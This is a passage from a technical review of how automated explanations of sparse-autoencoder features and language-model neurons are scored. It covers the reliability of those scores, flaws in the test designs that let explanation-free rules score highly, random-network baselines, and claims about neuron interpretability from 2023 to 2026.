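The averages for the two models also rise and fall together. If each feature had its own random selection of texts, the effects of those selections should mostly cancel out in an average over more than 150 features, so something about each draw must have affected most features in both models. Perhaps each draw used the same positions in every feature's top 100, but the paper does not discuss the pattern.

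These shifts matter because van der Ben and colleagues used the simple formula for draws, which Liljequist and colleagues advise against when whole runs differ in this way. Van der Ben and colleagues also interpret the negative values as less consistent than chance, but shifts between runs could produce such values by themselves. A rough estimate of the consistency version, based on the published averages and standard deviations, is about 0.12 for Pythia-160M and 0.04 for Apertus-8B. The correction is too small to make the score reliable. Scores from a single run on Pythia-160M could correlate with the quality of the explanations at about 0.35 at most, by the square-root rule above.

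This result may not fully apply to OpenAI's simulation score for another reason. Van der Ben and colleagues describe a simulator that predicts the activation at every token, but in the simulation prompt they print, they ask for only one number per text. If they used that prompt, they tested a coarser score than OpenAI's.

### Comparing SAE designs

SAE papers often use these scores to argue that one way of building an SAE gives more interpretable features than another. Van der Ben and colleagues compared three designs for each model: a standard SAE, BatchTopK (which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller sets of features inside larger ones). They then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the design and how much from the pipeline.

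The sample drawn accounted for 50 percent of the variation in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the corpus for 38, the explainer for 5, the wording for 4 and the SAE design for 2. The paper's main text gives 59 percent for the sample, but the full table in its appendix gives 50. These shares add up to about 100 percent without counting the lasting differences between features, so they only compare the sources of change with one another. Together, the pipeline choices accounted for more of the variation than the SAE design for every score on both models.

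Four sources combined can more easily outweigh one, and the SAE design was not always the smallest source. For detection on Apertus-8B, the design accounted for 15 percent, more than the explainer or the wording. The BatchTopK SAE's average detection score there was 0.70, while each of the others averaged 0.62, a gap of at least half a standard deviation. But the same BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.62 in the explainer experiment, apparently with the same corpus, explainer and scorer. A researcher who saw such a gap between two papers could easily attribute it to the SAE design when it had another cause.

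### Stable averages and unstable rankings

Apart from the random draws, most averages were fairly stable. Across the four corpora, the average simulation score on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 and the average detection score from 0.66 to 0.69. These averages alone may not show how much the choice of corpus matters.

Rankings of individual features were much less stable. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features in each condition. On Pythia-160M, the lists for simulation shared about seven features across paraphrases and about four across explainers. Two lists from different draws shared fewer than one feature on average. The overlap was no better than chance across draws or across corpora.

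This matters most to people who pick out particular features, for example to steer a model or to inspect by hand. It also matters when researchers present their results by showing the highest-scoring features or neurons, as they often do, since some of these will have scored high mainly because the sample happened to suit them.

Which features researchers can score also depends on the corpus. Of the 258 Pythia-160M features that activated on at least one text in the Pile, only 190 did so in all four corpora.

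### When the meaning depends on the corpus

Van der Ben and colleagues do not treat every change in score between corpora as an error. A feature may be specific to a domain, with a clear pattern in code and none in Wikipedia, and a good score should then differ between the two.

They doubt this explains everything, because scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. For simulation, drawing new texts from the Pile changed the scores about as much as switching to a different corpus did, so sampling alone could account for much of the instability. For detection on Apertus-8B, switching the corpus changed the scores less than redrawing the texts did.

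The explanations can also change with the corpus. Gemini Flash explained one Apertus-8B feature as representing headings and titles when it saw texts from the Pile, physical properties and processes for C4, the attribution of statements for Wikipedia, and assembly code for GitHub. The simulation scores were all between 0.68 and 0.82, which Van der Ben and colleagues give as an example of stable scores. But the four explanations have little in common, so at least three must be incomplete or wrong as general accounts of the feature. Each was scored on the kind of text used to produce it, so its score doesn't measure how well it describes the feature on other kinds of text.

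Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found the same problem before language models wrote the explanations. They treated each of the 768 coordinates of BERT's final layer as a neuron and looked for the sentences that activated it most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia were about events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

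Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14 percent of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. But the patterns changed with the dataset the sentences came from, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Random directions in the same layer, which combine many neurons, produced patterns as often as single neurons did.

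Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences from one dataset occupy their own region of activation space, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours and may share a topic unrelated to what the direction represents elsewhere. The annotators also sometimes saw patterns that were not there.

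Some neurons did behave consistently. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This held for 23 to 30 percent of neuron–word pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9 percent in all four. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. Testing only on Quora would have missed that the interpretation "the meaning of songs" fails on Wikipedia.

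### How many runs a score needs

Averaging over several draws makes a score more reliable. If one run has reliability $\rho$, the average of $m$ runs has a reliability of

$$\frac{m\rho}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

By the rough estimates above, a simulation score would need about 22 draws on Pythia-160M and 70 on Apertus-8B to reach 0.75. That many draws would take a lot of compute, and simulation already takes more than any other score. A larger test in a single run should have a similar effect to more draws.

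Rare concepts need especially large samples. Yan and colleagues derive a limit on the sampling error of the AUC. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error from $n$ random inputs is no larger than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\rho_c(1-\rho_c)\,n}}$$

where $\rho_c$ is the share of inputs that contain the concept. A concept found in one input in a thousand needs about 250 times as many inputs as one found in half of them for the same guarantee. Importance sampling can reduce this cost.

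As a less demanding precaution, Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation on several random draws before interpreting the scores. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the lists of top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. They also want papers to report the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws and the explainer.

Their figures may not carry over to neurons such as those in GPT-2 XL, because the experiments covered only SAE features, from one layer in each of two models. SAE features activate more rarely than most neurons, so a small sample may be a bigger problem for them. The experiments also used only two explainers and one scorer. *C²R* (2026), which introduces a way of training SAEs, used both GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 as scorers to judge whether features would activate on unseen texts. The two models' scores had correlations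 between 0.81 and 0.94. This suggests that the choice between these two scorers matters less than the choice of texts, but the models come from the same company and may make similar mistakes.

None of the features had a known answer, and van der Ben and colleagues say they studied reliability, not validity. Detection may be the steadiest of the four scores and still be higher for a wrong explanation than for the right one. Researchers could check this by repeating the experiment on units with known descriptions.

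## Scores reached without reading the explanation or without a trained network

A score can be stable across runs because the test items reveal the answers every time. To check for this, researchers can score a feature with its own explanation, then again with a blank explanation or another feature's explanation as a control. If the score barely drops, it isn't evidence about the explanation, even if it is high.

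Chen adds a comparison with explanation-free rules, which answer the scorer's questions from the way a program built the test items, without using the explanation or the text. If $S$ is the best score such a rule gets on the same items, a scorer has to satisfy

$$\text{score with the real explanation} > S \ge \text{score with a shuffled explanation}$$

where "shuffled" means that the explanation comes from another feature. A scorer that meets this standard has used the explanation, but the explanation may still be wrong. If a feature fires only on years in the 1980s, "years" will easily beat a shuffled explanation about cooking.

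### Counting the marks

In fuzzing, the scorer decides whether the marked tokens in a text fit the explanation. Chen examined fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for SAE features from GPT-2 small. A typical run has 20 texts that activate the feature and five that don't.

The program that builds these items marks activating and non-activating texts differently. In an activating text, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30 percent of the highest in that text. In a non-activating text, it marks random tokens, and the number of marks is the average number of active tokens in the activating texts, rounded up. That average includes active tokens below the 30 percent threshold, so the non-activating texts get more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

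Suppose each activating text has an activation of 10 on one token and 2 on another. The 2 is below the threshold of 3, so the text gets one mark. Each non-activating text gets two marks, because the activating text has two active tokens, counting the one below the threshold. A stored run for feature 24047 also has one mark on every activating text and two on every other text. The rule "answer yes unless there are two marks" gets all 25 items right.

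The table gives the balanced accuracy of three such rules on 1,001 runs for 500 GPT-2 features and 27 runs for 12 Gemma-2-2B features.

| Method | Information it uses | GPT-2 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, unless the text has the non-activating texts' number of marks | that number, and the text's marks | 0.969 | 0.981 |
| Yes, if the text has fewer marks than the most-marked text in the run | all the marks in the run | 0.905 | 0.837 |
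| Yes, if the marks form one unbroken span | the text's marks | 0.924 | 0.730 |
| Language-model scorers | the explanation and the marked text | 0.838 | 0.794 |

The first rule has an unfair advantage because it has to be given the number of marks on the non-activating texts, which the other two don't need. Chen found those two after looking at the data, then tested them on 500 new GPT-2 features, where they reached 0.902 and 0.913, against 0.844 for the language models. On the Gemma features, only the first rule clearly beat the scorers.

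Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them with the public scoring code. The code also reproduced the order of the items in all 2,030 stored runs, which is good evidence that the rebuilt marks are right. The problem also occurs in EleutherAI's current library, which marks the same position in every non-activating text but in only about 4 percent of activating ones. A rule that checks this position reaches 0.978.

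A rule that uses only the marks can gain only as much as the marking of the two kinds of text differs:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + D)$$

Here $D$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of marks on activating and non-activating texts. It is 0 if the program marks both kinds in the same way and 1 if their marks never coincide. In the run for feature 24047, $D$ is 1, so a perfect score is possible. If half of the activating texts also had two marks, $D$ would be 0.5 for the mark counts, and no rule based on counting marks could score above 0.75.

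Chen removed the difference by giving the non-activating texts the same patterns of marks as the activating ones. The first rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance. Llama-3.1-70B had scored 0.861 on the original items in the same experiment, and its score changed by only 0.001, so it had not been counting marks. The difference had not inflated the model's score, but it meant that the original score could not prove the model had used the explanation.

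### Guessing the position of the peak

Neuronpedia's stored GPT-2 texts are 17 tokens long and cut around the feature's strongest activation, so the activation peaks on the ninth token in 91.3 percent of the activating texts. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the others, for every text and feature, gives an average correlation of 0.732.

A simple case shows why this guess scores so well. Suppose only the ninth token fires in each of 20 activating texts, always at the same strength, and nothing fires in five other texts. Across the 425 tokens, the guess matches all 20 peaks and adds five false ones, which gives a correlation of 0.89. The real average is lower because activations vary in strength and some occur away from the centre.

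Models given the explanation scored lower than the guess. On 49 features where the guess scored about 0.72, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.386, and Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, averaged 0.478. Chen also trained a small model on these texts to predict which tokens fire. It scored 0.526 on new features when it had the explanations and 0.438 when it was trained without them. A model trained on such data can therefore look like a competent simulator even though it learned mostly from the texts and their layout.

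The position of the marks may also have influenced one of the fuzzing scorers. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted activating texts with an unmarked centre token 24 percentage points less often than other activating texts in the same run. Llama-3.1-70B's acceptance rate was only about 4 points lower on the same texts, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that the texts were not just harder to judge.

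### Credit for finding the right texts

Top-and-random scoring also gives a simulator credit for telling top excerpts from random ones. Chen measured how large this credit can be on 400 of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL neurons. The GPT-4 simulator's correlation averaged 0.160. Predicting each excerpt's true average activation at every token would have scored 0.288.

Nobody could make those predictions from an explanation, because they require the real activations. No predictions that stay constant within each excerpt can score above 0.288. But a rule that uses no activations scores 0.227. OpenAI's files list the five top excerpts first, and the rule predicts 1 throughout those five and 0 throughout the rest. It scores higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 couldn't have used this rule, because it wasn't given the order of the excerpts.

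For flat predictions, only the between-excerpt term of Chen's identity remains:

$$r = \sqrt{B}\; r_b$$

As before, $B$ is the between-excerpt share of the real activations' variance, and $r_b$ is the correlation of the excerpt averages.

Suppose a test has five top excerpts and five random ones, each of 64 tokens. The neuron's activation is 10 on four tokens in each top excerpt and 0 everywhere else. The variance between excerpts is 0.098 and the total variance is 3.03, so $B$ is 0.032. A simulator that predicts 5 throughout the top excerpts and 0 throughout the random ones has an $r_b$ of 1, so its score is √0.032, or 0.18. That is higher than GPT-4's average, although the simulator's predictions don't distinguish the four tokens where the neuron fires from the rest of the excerpt. The explanation it uses could be as vague as "legal documents", if all the top excerpts come from legal documents.

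A simulator that predicts 10 on four tokens in each top excerpt, but always the wrong four, scores −0.03, even though it has identified the same excerpts. The score is therefore higher for a simulator that spreads its predictions over a whole passage when it is uncertain.

Some of this credit is deserved, because a neuron may respond to legal documents in general, and an explanation that names them should score well. But a single correlation doesn't show where the credit comes from. When Jev simulated the same 400 neurons from GPT-4's explanations, its score averaged 0.197, which was 0.037 higher than GPT-4's. About 0.027 of that lead came from telling the excerpts apart and only 0.010 from the tokens within them.

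### Scores without the giveaways

Chen also built a fairer simulation test for 49 GPT-2 features. Each feature had about ten 64-token stretches of web text. Half of them activated the feature, with the peak activation at a random position. Guessing the centre token now scored 0.003.

On these texts, Jev averaged 0.331 with the real explanation and 0.013 with a shuffled one, and the real explanation did better for 46 of the 49 features. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.194 and 0.019. These large drops show that both models used the explanations. Most of Jev's score came from locating tokens, with 0.285 from the within-excerpt part and 0.045 from the between-excerpt part. In detection, which has no marks to count, Jev's balanced accuracy fell from 0.803 to 0.504 when Chen shuffled the explanations.

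Jev scored higher on Neuronpedia's cropped texts (0.478) than on the fairer ones (0.331), but the centred peak doesn't seem to be the reason. In a follow-up that varied length and cropping separately, centring the peak made almost no difference, while using 17 tokens instead of 64 raised Jev's score by 0.084.

It is also unclear whether the giveaways have led researchers to rank features or SAEs wrongly. Jev's scores on the cropped texts had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the scores from guessing the centre and 0.73 with Jev's scores on the fairer texts. Chen concluded, by a criterion fixed in advance, that the data did not show harm to the rankings, but the test may not be sensitive enough to detect it. When Chen deliberately added a centre cue, the scores rose but the order of the features hardly changed, so there was little reordering to detect.

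Chen could check the effect of the marks directly for one published comparison, in which a Gemma-2-9B SAE with 131,000 features had a median fuzzing score of 0.76 and one with 16,000 had 0.73. Counting marks favoured the smaller SAE, so a scorer that relied on the count would have narrowed the published gap rather than created it. When Llama-3.1-70B was the scorer, replacing the marks changed the gap by only 0.004. But Llama's scores did not match the published order even with the original marks, so this small change is weak support for the published result.

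### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Shuffling explanations tests whether the scorer uses them. Researchers can also test whether a high score depends on anything the subject model learned. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. Others had random embeddings too, or were the models as they were before training.

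A language model explained and scored 100 features from each SAE. In many settings, the fuzzing and detection scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones. The difference was larger for small models and nearly zero for the largest.

Heap and colleagues also ran a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so two occurrences of "tasks" had nothing in common at the input. This control scored near chance, far below a network with random weights in which each token kept the same embedding.

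This makes sense if much of the structure comes from the text. Under superposition, a list of activations is a sum of a few concept directions, $x = \sum_j a_j g_j$. If a random layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$, the result is

$$Wx = \sum_j a_j\,(W g_j)$$

The amounts $a_j$ stay the same when the directions change, so if only a few were large before, only a few are large now, and an SAE can still look for them. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random layers with such a step sometimes made their output look even sparser than their input. They did not determine which effect matters more in the language models.

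The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $i$ in its top examples. A feature that fires only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In random ones it stayed low. Examples from the random versions of Pythia-6.9B include features that fire only on "trainers", "papers" or "small".

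### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature activates, and a decoder, which holds the direction each feature adds to the copy. In one baseline, the decoder directions started at random and had to stay close to their starting points during training. In another, the encoder directions were random and never changed.

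GPT-4o mini wrote explanations for 200 features from each SAE on Gemma-2-2B, then judged 50 activating and 50 random texts per feature. Its average accuracy was 0.88 with the nearly random decoder and 0.90 with a fully trained SAE of the same design. With the random encoder, only about 30 percent of the features scored above 0.7.

The first result is less damaging than it sounds. An explanation describes when a feature activates, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder in that baseline could learn freely. The decoder could also learn, as long as each of its directions kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction within this limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with another direction it has learned. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about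 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the limit makes it practically impossible for a feature to match a given concept's direction exactly, but a partial match may be enough.

The random encoder is therefore the stricter test, and its features did much worse. The 2023 post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* had earlier reported a similar result for a feed-forward layer of Pythia-70M. Learned features scored higher than random directions, and suppressing the random directions' weak activations did not noticeably raise their scores.

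Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with known answers. They generated activations from 3,200 known directions, some of which appeared far more often than others. Four SAE designs each accounted for about 71 percent of the variance in the data. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the known directions, nearly all of them frequent ones, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. So an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the directions that produced them. Explanations could still describe the SAE's features correctly even if those features don't match the known directions.

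### How to interpret the random baselines

Researchers disagree about whether anything went wrong in these experiments and, if so, what. In an online discussion of the random-network result, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter blamed the evaluation method and expected features from random networks to look much worse when inspected. Another pointed out that random networks still have features for single tokens, which are the easiest to explain and to score. A third possibility raised there is that SAEs learn features of the text rather than of the model.

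The entropy results support the second explanation. In random networks, scores tended to fall as a feature's activation spread over more tokens. Trained networks also had features that fired on many different tokens and still scored well. An average over all features hides these high-scoring features because it depends on how many easy features the SAE has. Suppose single-token features score 0.95 and abstract ones 0.7. An SAE with nine single-token features for every abstract one averages 0.925. An SAE with equal numbers of each averages only 0.825, even though a larger share of its features are abstract.

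Other comparisons did show a difference between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite a control from Anthropic's 2023 work on a one-layer model. When the model's weights were random, many of its SAE features responded to single tokens, but Anthropic's researchers couldn't make sense of most of the others. Heap and colleagues also mention a study of chess-playing networks in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure after training. They suggest that language may be unusual because its concepts are already sparse in the text, while a useful chess concept need not be rare.

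The scores may still be right about the explanations. If a feature in a random network fires only on "tasks", then "the word 'tasks'" is the correct explanation and should score highly. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE might be faithfully describing the simple computation that a random network performs. But the high score is not evidence that the model learned anything. Both papers draw similarly limited conclusions, and Korznikov and colleagues call theirs a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

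Researchers can also check whether a feature reappears when they train the SAE again from a different random start. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75 percent of the other runs. Compared with features that almost never reappeared, those that almost always did had higher detection scores, and removing them damaged the model's predictions far more. Explanations mentioned substrings of words for 39 percent of the unstable features and 11 percent of the stable ones. Recurrence can help identify features that affect the model's predictions, but it can't show that an explanation is right.

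### One explanation for many features

An explanation can also be accurate without distinguishing its feature from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 SAE features that researchers had labelled by hand in two models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82 percent of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "Plural nouns" covered 101 features.

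McCann measures how much a label narrows down the choice of feature. With $N$ features, and $n_a$ of them sharing label $a$, the label provides

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

bits of information. Identifying one of 722 features takes 9.50 bits, and the labels provide 6.65. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven features.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The labels come from two models and many layers, and features in different layers may respond to the same thing. Two features that both fire on plural nouns should have the same description. Many of the labelled features also concern singular and plural forms, so their labels are more likely to overlap than those of a random selection. But the researchers' notes show that some of the "plural nouns" features differ. One fires in algebra, for example, and another in several languages.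 For those features, the short label omits something its writer had noticed.

McCann expects machine-written explanations to overlap at least as much but did not measure them. Counting identical labels might miss the overlap, because explainers tend to write longer sentences that seldom match word for word. For example, Heap and colleagues found a feature in a random network that fired on the fragment "lat". Its explanation began "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts", which would fit a vast number of features even if no other label had the same wording.

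Detection usually can't reveal such overlap because it tests each feature separately. Suppose one feature fires on years in the 1980s and another on years in the 1990s, and both have the explanation "years". If the negatives are random texts without years, both explanations can score perfectly. A shuffled explanation, taken from an unrelated feature, would score poorly, so the shuffling control wouldn't reveal the problem either.

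McCann proposes a discrimination score for these cases. It uses pairs of texts, one that activates the feature but not a similar feature, and one that does the reverse. The score is the share of pairs in which the scorer gives higher confidence to the first text. The explanation "years" fits "1984" and "1994" equally well, so it would score about 0.5, while "years in the 1980s" fits only "1984" and could reach 1. EleutherAI had already tried texts that activate neighbouring features as negatives, and McCann's score makes the comparison systematic. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, also counts success on hard negatives and in distinguishing similar features as stronger evidence for a description than success on ordinary unseen texts.

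Another proposal, which requires less computation, divides each detection score by the number of features that share the label. This would divide the score of a "plural nouns" feature by 101 even if the label were exactly right, and rewording the label as "nouns in the plural" would avoid the penalty. The discrimination score doesn't have this flaw, but it takes roughly 32 times as much scoring as detection, and McCann has not yet tested it on real explanations.

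## Explaining whole models: what scores reported from 2023 to 2026 show

Researchers also use explanation scores to judge whether people can understand a whole network neuron by neuron. In 2023, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of its explanations for GPT-2 XL scored poorly. Nick Cammarata, who started that project, later moved to the AI startup Goodfire and became much more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he estimated that about 90 percent of the "neuron poles" in a current language model have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron that takes large values of both signs has two poles.

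The main figures from this period don't form a single trend, because they count different things.

| Study | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 0.15 on average | simulation score, with GPT-4 as the simulator |
| Choi and colleagues, 2024 | 0.61 on average | simulation score, with a simulator trained for the task |
| Cammarata, October 2026 | about 90% | poles with one main job |
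| Tigges and colleagues, November 2026 | 95% | correct answers about whether a neuron fires in a passage |
| Shone and Dunlap, November 2026 | about 1% or less | sampled cases in which a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once |

### GPT-2 XL in 2023

OpenAI said over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation scoring at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues later put the number at roughly 1,700. Cammarata now says the project found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, which would be about 5,200. The count depends heavily on the criterion, but all of these counts are small. OpenAI also judged most of the well-explained neurons to be "not very interesting", and found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not explain well.

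Scores rose when OpenAI used stronger explainers, had GPT-4 revise its explanations in light of counterexamples, or trained subject models with different activation functions. But Atkinson and Feucht write that scores rise slowly as the explainer grows and "plummet" as the subject model grows. Scores were also lower in deeper layers, which OpenAI suggested might be why its method worked poorly on larger models.

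A low average score could come from the simulator rather than the explanations or the neurons. Chen's later experiment makes this less likely, because the average rose only slightly when Jev replaced GPT-4 as the simulator.

Bills and colleagues also looked for units that would be easier to explain than neurons. They considered directions, which are weighted sums of a layer's neurons. If $x_t$ is the list of the neurons' activations on token $t$, a direction with weights $v$ has the activation $v \cdot x_t$. They started with random weights, had GPT-4 explain the direction, and simulated activations $\hat a_t$ from the explanation. They then held the simulated activations fixed and changed the weights to increase

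$$r(v) = \mathrm{corr}_t\,(v \cdot x_t,\ \hat a_t)$$

The gradient of this correlation shows how to adjust each weight. After the adjustment, GPT-4 explained the new direction, and the cycle repeated.

For example, suppose one neuron fires at 5 on years and phone numbers, and another fires at 5 on phone numbers only. On a year, a phone number and two other tokens, the first neuron's activations are (5, 5, 0, 0). The explanation "years" leads to the predictions (10, 0, 0, 0), which have a correlation of 0.58 with those activations. Subtracting the second neuron's activations from the first's gives (5, 0, 0, 0) and raises the correlation to 1.

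In layer 10, the optimised directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. So GPT-4 could write high-scoring explanations for some directions in that layer. But the procedure adjusts the direction and the explanation to fit each other, and does not require that the network use the resulting direction. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, a trained weighting of 16 random neurons detected a concept almost as well as a weighting of 16 neurons with suitable explanations. With 6,400 neurons to combine, many concepts may have a matching direction that the network never uses.

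### A trained explainer and simulator

Choi and colleagues at Transluce reported much higher scores in 2024 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They generated many explanations for each neuron and let a simulator choose among them:

1. GPT-4o mini wrote 50 explanations for each of 2,000 neurons, using 10 to 20 of the excerpts with the strongest activations.
2. The simulator scored all 50, and the researchers kept the best.
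3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to write the winning explanation directly from the excerpts.
4. The tuned explainer wrote 25 explanations for every neuron in the model, and the simulator again picked the best.

They treated positive and negative activations separately, though the two are sometimes related. For example, one neuron has its most negative activations on places in the American Northwest and its most positive ones on phrases such as "east coast". The whole job cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

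Sampling several explanations and keeping the best can raise a neuron's score considerably. For one neuron in the last layer, five sampled explanations scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The best one listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", while the worst mentioned "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation".

Choi and colleagues made the simulator by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on explanations paired with real activations. They trained a first version on explanations picked at random. They then used that version to select the best explanations for a new set of neurons, and trained the final simulator on those explanations.

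To compare the explainer with people, four experts described a few neurons, and the one who consistently scored higher, who was one of the authors, went on to describe 100. This person saw the same excerpts as the explainer and could check a description's score before revising it. On new excerpts, the automated explanations averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with an untrained simulator, Llama-3.1-70B with OpenAI's prompt, and got 0.38 for the automated explanations and 0.34 for the human ones. The explainer therefore still scored higher when the simulator had not learned from its style, but it had 25 attempts per neuron, while the human averaged three.

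The comparison with OpenAI's results is less reliable. The trained simulator accounts for 0.23 of the rise from 0.15 to 0.61, because the same explanations scored 0.23 lower with the untrained simulator. The rest could come from better explanations, a different subject model or different test texts. Choi and colleagues scored explanations on 20 top excerpts and five random ones, whereas OpenAI used five of each.

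A trained simulator can also predict activations accurately without using an explanation the way a person would. Choi and colleagues warn that it might learn uninterpretable patterns linking descriptions to activations, and so give higher scores to less readable descriptions. It might also learn to predict activations mostly from the input text rather than the explanation, as Chen's small trained model did. Scoring Transluce's simulator with blank or shuffled explanations would show whether it does this too, but Choi and colleagues report no such control.

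Choosing the explanation with the highest score also favors lucky scores. If 25 explanations were equally good and chance moved each score by about 0.05, the highest score would still be about 0.1 above the average. Choi and colleagues tested for this by scoring the winners for 100 neurons on new excerpts, and the scores differed from the originals by only 0.04 on average. So luck with particular excerpts explains little of the result.

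Testing on new excerpts doesn't remove faults that the selection test and the final test share. Both used mostly top-activating text, so an explanation that was too broad, or that missed triggers appearing only at weaker activations, could score well on both. When Choi and colleagues later used the explanations, they found "bible" neurons that were active on examples with nothing biblical in them.

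### The claim that neurons are already clean

Interest in neurons revived before Cammarata's essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and traced circuits directly through the neurons.

Cammarata's argument starts with InceptionV1, an early image classifier that supplied some of the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. One responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and he now thinks it detects a V shape they share. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret. When he trained a version with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

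He argues that most of what still looks like polysemanticity is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends from one use to related ones. For instance, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, a neuron's triggers could be unrelated.

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. About 90 percent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its seemingly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat",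 but his tool missed this connection because it only looked at earlier text. He kept a rough number in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without one.

The "DIY" neuron shows why 90 percent can't be compared with OpenAI's 1.7 percent. Cammarata can count its triggers as one job because he can see how one grew out of another. A simulator needs an explanation that mentions all of them, so "the letters iy" would score poorly even though the neuron is comprehensible. The judgement that triggers belong together is also flexible, because people are good at finding connections after the fact. The annotators in the BERT study found patterns in 14 percent of randomly chosen sets of sentences. That is far below 90 percent, but they weren't counting links like the one between a ship and a steam engine.

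### Goodfire's tests of its descriptions

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published the companion study in November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks called experts.

The first step was to find which activations matter. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This finding can hold alongside a seemingly contrary earlier result for ResNet-50, in which the top 100 of 50,000 images accounted for only about 1.5 percent of a neuron's effect, because those images were just the top 0.2 percent.

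Tigges and colleagues next traced which other neurons contribute to each activation and which are affected by it. They grouped activations with similar circuits into modes. One neuron that responds to Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes, but most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The analysis includes random directions as baselines, which is sensible because random directions in BERT had produced recognisable patterns as often as its neurons did. The researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

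Research agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in four ways.

In detection tests, a judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the comparison passages were random text. The result is strong, but random text seldom exposes a description that is too broad. If one token in 5,000 is a word for stopping, the wrong description of the negated "stop" neuron would still reach a balanced accuracy of 99 percent on 65-token passages.

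In mode classification, the task is to identify which of a neuron's several modes an activation belongs to. This test addresses a weakness of ordinary detection, where a description can score well even if it covers only the most common trigger.

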